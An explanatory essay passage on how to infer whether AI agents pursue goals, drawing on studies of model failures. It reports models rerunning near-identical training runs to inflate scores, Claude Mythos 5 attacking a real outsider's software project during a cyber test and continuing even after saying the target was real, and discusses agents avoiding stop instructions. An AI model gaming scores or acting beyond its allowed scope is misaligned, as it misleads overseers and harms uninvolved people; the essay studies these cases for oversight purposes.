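Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on exam questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors were. Long attempts were more incoherent than short attempts at the same question, though about equally accurate, so the difficulty of the tasks doesn't fully explain the pattern. Larger models were less incoherent than smaller ones on easy questions but tended to be more incoherent on the hardest. The researchers therefore expect the failures of advanced systems to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

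But the measure is based on results, and a system can pursue one goal throughout and still get varied results, as a fairly good archer does when arrows land all round the bullseye. Conversely, a model that wrote a different useless program every time would fail all ten tests in every run, so its variance would be zero and it would count as perfectly coherent. Random errors are good evidence that a system was not steadily pursuing some rival goal, but much weaker evidence that it had no goal.

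In one experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained networks of different sizes to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, their systematic error shrank faster than their random error. The researchers attribute this to larger networks learning the right objective sooner than they learn to stay on course over a long series of steps.

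### Long effort and small gain

Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that the research group Epoch AI asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a new technique for training AI models, and gave each 3,000 hours of processor time for experiments. Epoch AI compared the results with a technique that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15 per cent of the human technique's gain, after an adjustment for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

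Lack of ability probably explains much of this. Newer models that seemed to have memorised the human technique still did not fully solve the task, so having the right idea wasn't enough. But Fable 5 was not a poor experimenter in general. When the company Prime Intellect set models the narrower problem of training a small language model in fewer steps, Fable 5 was one of two that did far better than the rest. No model in that contest found a fundamentally new method either.

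Once they were struggling, Fable 5 and Sol both repeated almost identical training runs so that chance variation would make a useless method look better. Inability doesn't explain this. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Repeating a run can raise the reported score without improving the method, so the two goals led to different actions here, as reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level did in the video game. The repeats fit the goal of a good score much better than the goal of a good method.

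Owen and Bye are more cautious, and say it is unclear how far the models were cheating, confused or incoherent. The models may also have changed goals partway, first looking for a good method and then, when they couldn't find one, settling for a good score. In that case, their inability to find a good method would help explain why their goal changed.

### A harmful attempt that did no harm

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking abilities of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model's task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, it took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case, it tried to attack a software project run by someone unconnected to the test. UK AISI's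 *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. As with Shivpuri's harmless packages, we can learn little from this outcome about what the attempt was aimed at.

Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as simulated. Levine points out that the same behaviour can fit many combinations of goals and beliefs about the world. Mythos 5 might have had a harmless goal and a false belief about its target, or it might have had enough information to know that the target was real and carried on regardless.

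*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate these possibilities by replaying the run in a simulation. Mythos 5 had been working from a summary of its progress. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to this summary, all indicating that the target was a real person outside the exercise or that the model was on the real internet. They let the model carry on with its task in some replays, and asked it about the target and the limits of the exercise in others.

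After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was not part of the task. But when the researchers let it carry on, it continued the attack in every replay they observed, even with all 16 additions. People's answers are usually our best evidence of what they are trying to do, but this model's answers would have led an observer to expect it to stop.

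The replays make an innocent mistake less likely, but they don't rule out a false belief. The model may have treated the target as simulated while it was working, even though it answered differently when asked. Järviniemi and colleagues found that it often gave bad reasons for thinking the target was simulated, and that its clearly bad reasons all favoured this conclusion, which allowed it to continue. They infer that its reasoning was biased towards whatever would let it complete the task, though they admit that this is difficult to establish. The replays were also simulations, and some models suspected this, so the researchers left out the results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

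If they are right, Mythos 5's goal was the protected data, and the attack was a means of getting it. We could check this with Sargeant's test for telling intended effects from side effects, by replaying the run and offering the model an easier, permitted route to the data. If it took that route and left the stranger alone, harming the stranger was not its goal. Knowing this would help us predict when the model might do something similar, though it would not make the attack acceptable.

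### What an unfinished record can support

The institute ended every run within an hour of the alarm, and UK AISI later identified 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs, a set that included runs of other models. Some of the stopped runs might have gone further, so these figures may understate what the agents would eventually have done. Because the institute stopped all the runs, not just the suspicious ones, its records are otherwise a fair sample. In contrast, users often interrupt coding sessions to correct the agent, so studying only interrupted sessions would make agents seem worse at staying on task than they are.

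How much we can infer from an unfinished record depends on whether the agent had reached a point where its possible goals required different actions. If we stop the video-game agent halfway through a level with the coin at the far end, we can't tell whether it was going for the coin or just moving right. If the coin was near the start and the agent has already run past it, we can tell that it wasn't going for the coin. Similarly, if we stop an agent after it has rewritten half the files in a project, all of them in one folder, we can't tell whether it was going to rewrite the whole project or only that folder.

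We can sometimes restart the agent to find out, as the replays of Mythos 5 did. But when Järviniemi and colleagues gave the same kind of summary to other models, five of them, from both Anthropic and OpenAI, also frequently continued the attack, even though they had never begun it. Agents often work from summaries during long tasks, so an agent that resumes a task may be relying largely on its notes to stay on course. Its resuming the task is therefore weaker evidence that the goal was represented inside the model before the interruption. The agent could still have a goal, since a person with a to-do list relies on notes too.

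An agent that loses its notes can look as if it has lost its goal. *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes a test of GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC, a set of reasoning puzzles. The official software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and eventually removed its older actions too. When testers kept the reasoning and condensed the older material instead of deleting it, the score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. In the original runs, the model kept losing its reasons for earlier moves, which an observer could have mistaken for a lack of ability or aimless wandering.

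Agents can also drift away from a task without being interrupted. To find out why, we could restart several copies from the same point. The copies should drift in different directions if small random errors are building up, but in the same direction if there is a competing goal. Mythos 5's answers drifted in one direction. The further it got with the task, the more often it said its target was simulated, although the evidence didn't support this.

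### Stopping on request

Suppose the user tells the agent to stop rewriting files, and it stops at once. One could argue that it never had the goal of rewriting the project, because a goal-directed system compensates for disturbances and the agent did nothing to get around the instruction. Perhaps its only goal was to do whatever the user wanted at the time.

Two copies of the agent could do exactly the same things all morning, until the user stops one of them at noon. The other finds a missing file, repairs a failed test and finishes the project at one o'clock, though it too would have stopped if the user had asked. If being ready to stop meant that an agent did not have the goal of rewriting the project, then the second copy did not have that goal either. That is hard to accept, because that copy overcame every obstacle and finished the job. And if the second copy had the goal at eleven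 o'clock, so did the first, because the two did not differ then.

The objection is right that the user's wishes matter to the agent's goal. A builder who stops work on an extension when the client cancels was still trying to build it until then, because the client wanted it. The agent can likewise have the goal of rewriting the project as part of a larger goal of doing what the user wants. Having a goal requires persisting through only some disturbances, and an instruction to stop may not be one of them.

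An agent's readiness to stop can help us identify its larger goal. An agent set on finishing the project regardless of what anyone wanted would have a reason to avoid being told to stop, for example by not reading its messages, while an agent working on it only for as long as the user wanted would not. If nobody tried to stop them, the two might behave identically.

Models often stopped when they had a clear instruction or an easy way out. When Zhong and colleagues let models end a task by flagging it for a human, GPT-5's pass rate on the contradictory tests fell from 54 to 9 per cent. The option made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1. When Järviniemi and colleagues added a section to the summary that told Mythos 5 not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 replays. Without that section, it had continued every time, despite all the evidence that its target was real. The 22 replays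 in which it held back seem a poor reason to think it was pursuing nothing in the others.

In all these cases, the model stops itself. If the user cuts the power, stopping is not the model's own action, and we learn nothing from it about the model's goal.

### Pursuit and control

An agent that its user can stop at any moment may be pursuing a goal, but it does not control whether it reaches that goal. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set "plausibly attainable goals" that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. By this definition, nobody can be in control of travelling faster than light, which is physically impossible, or of winning the lottery honestly, which can't be done reliably. We aren't in control of the sunrise either, because it will happen whatever we do. A thermostat reliably keeps a room at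 20°C, but the person who set that goal is in control, not the thermostat.

Pursuit doesn't have to meet these conditions, since people who buy lottery tickets are still pursuing wealth. An agent can also gain or lose control over reaching a goal while the goal stays the same. Chin and colleagues note that sending a person to the moon was implausible for most of history but had become plausibly attainable by the middle of the twentieth century. An inventor who built moon rockets in 1800 would have had the same goal as the Apollo engineers, but no control over reaching it.

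Chin and colleagues also define a goal as a desired state of the world or a non-empty set of such states. If these states have to be possible, then Hobbes did not have the goal of squaring the circle. But they describe getting caught in a loop of unobtainable goals as one way of losing control, which suggests that people can set goals they cannot reach. It seems better to treat attainability as a condition of control than as part of the definition of a goal.

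Chin and colleagues argue that an AI system can cause people to lose control without gaining any control itself. A failed pursuit can do this as well as a successful one. An agent searching a company's computers for a file that doesn't exist may delete files that the staff need.
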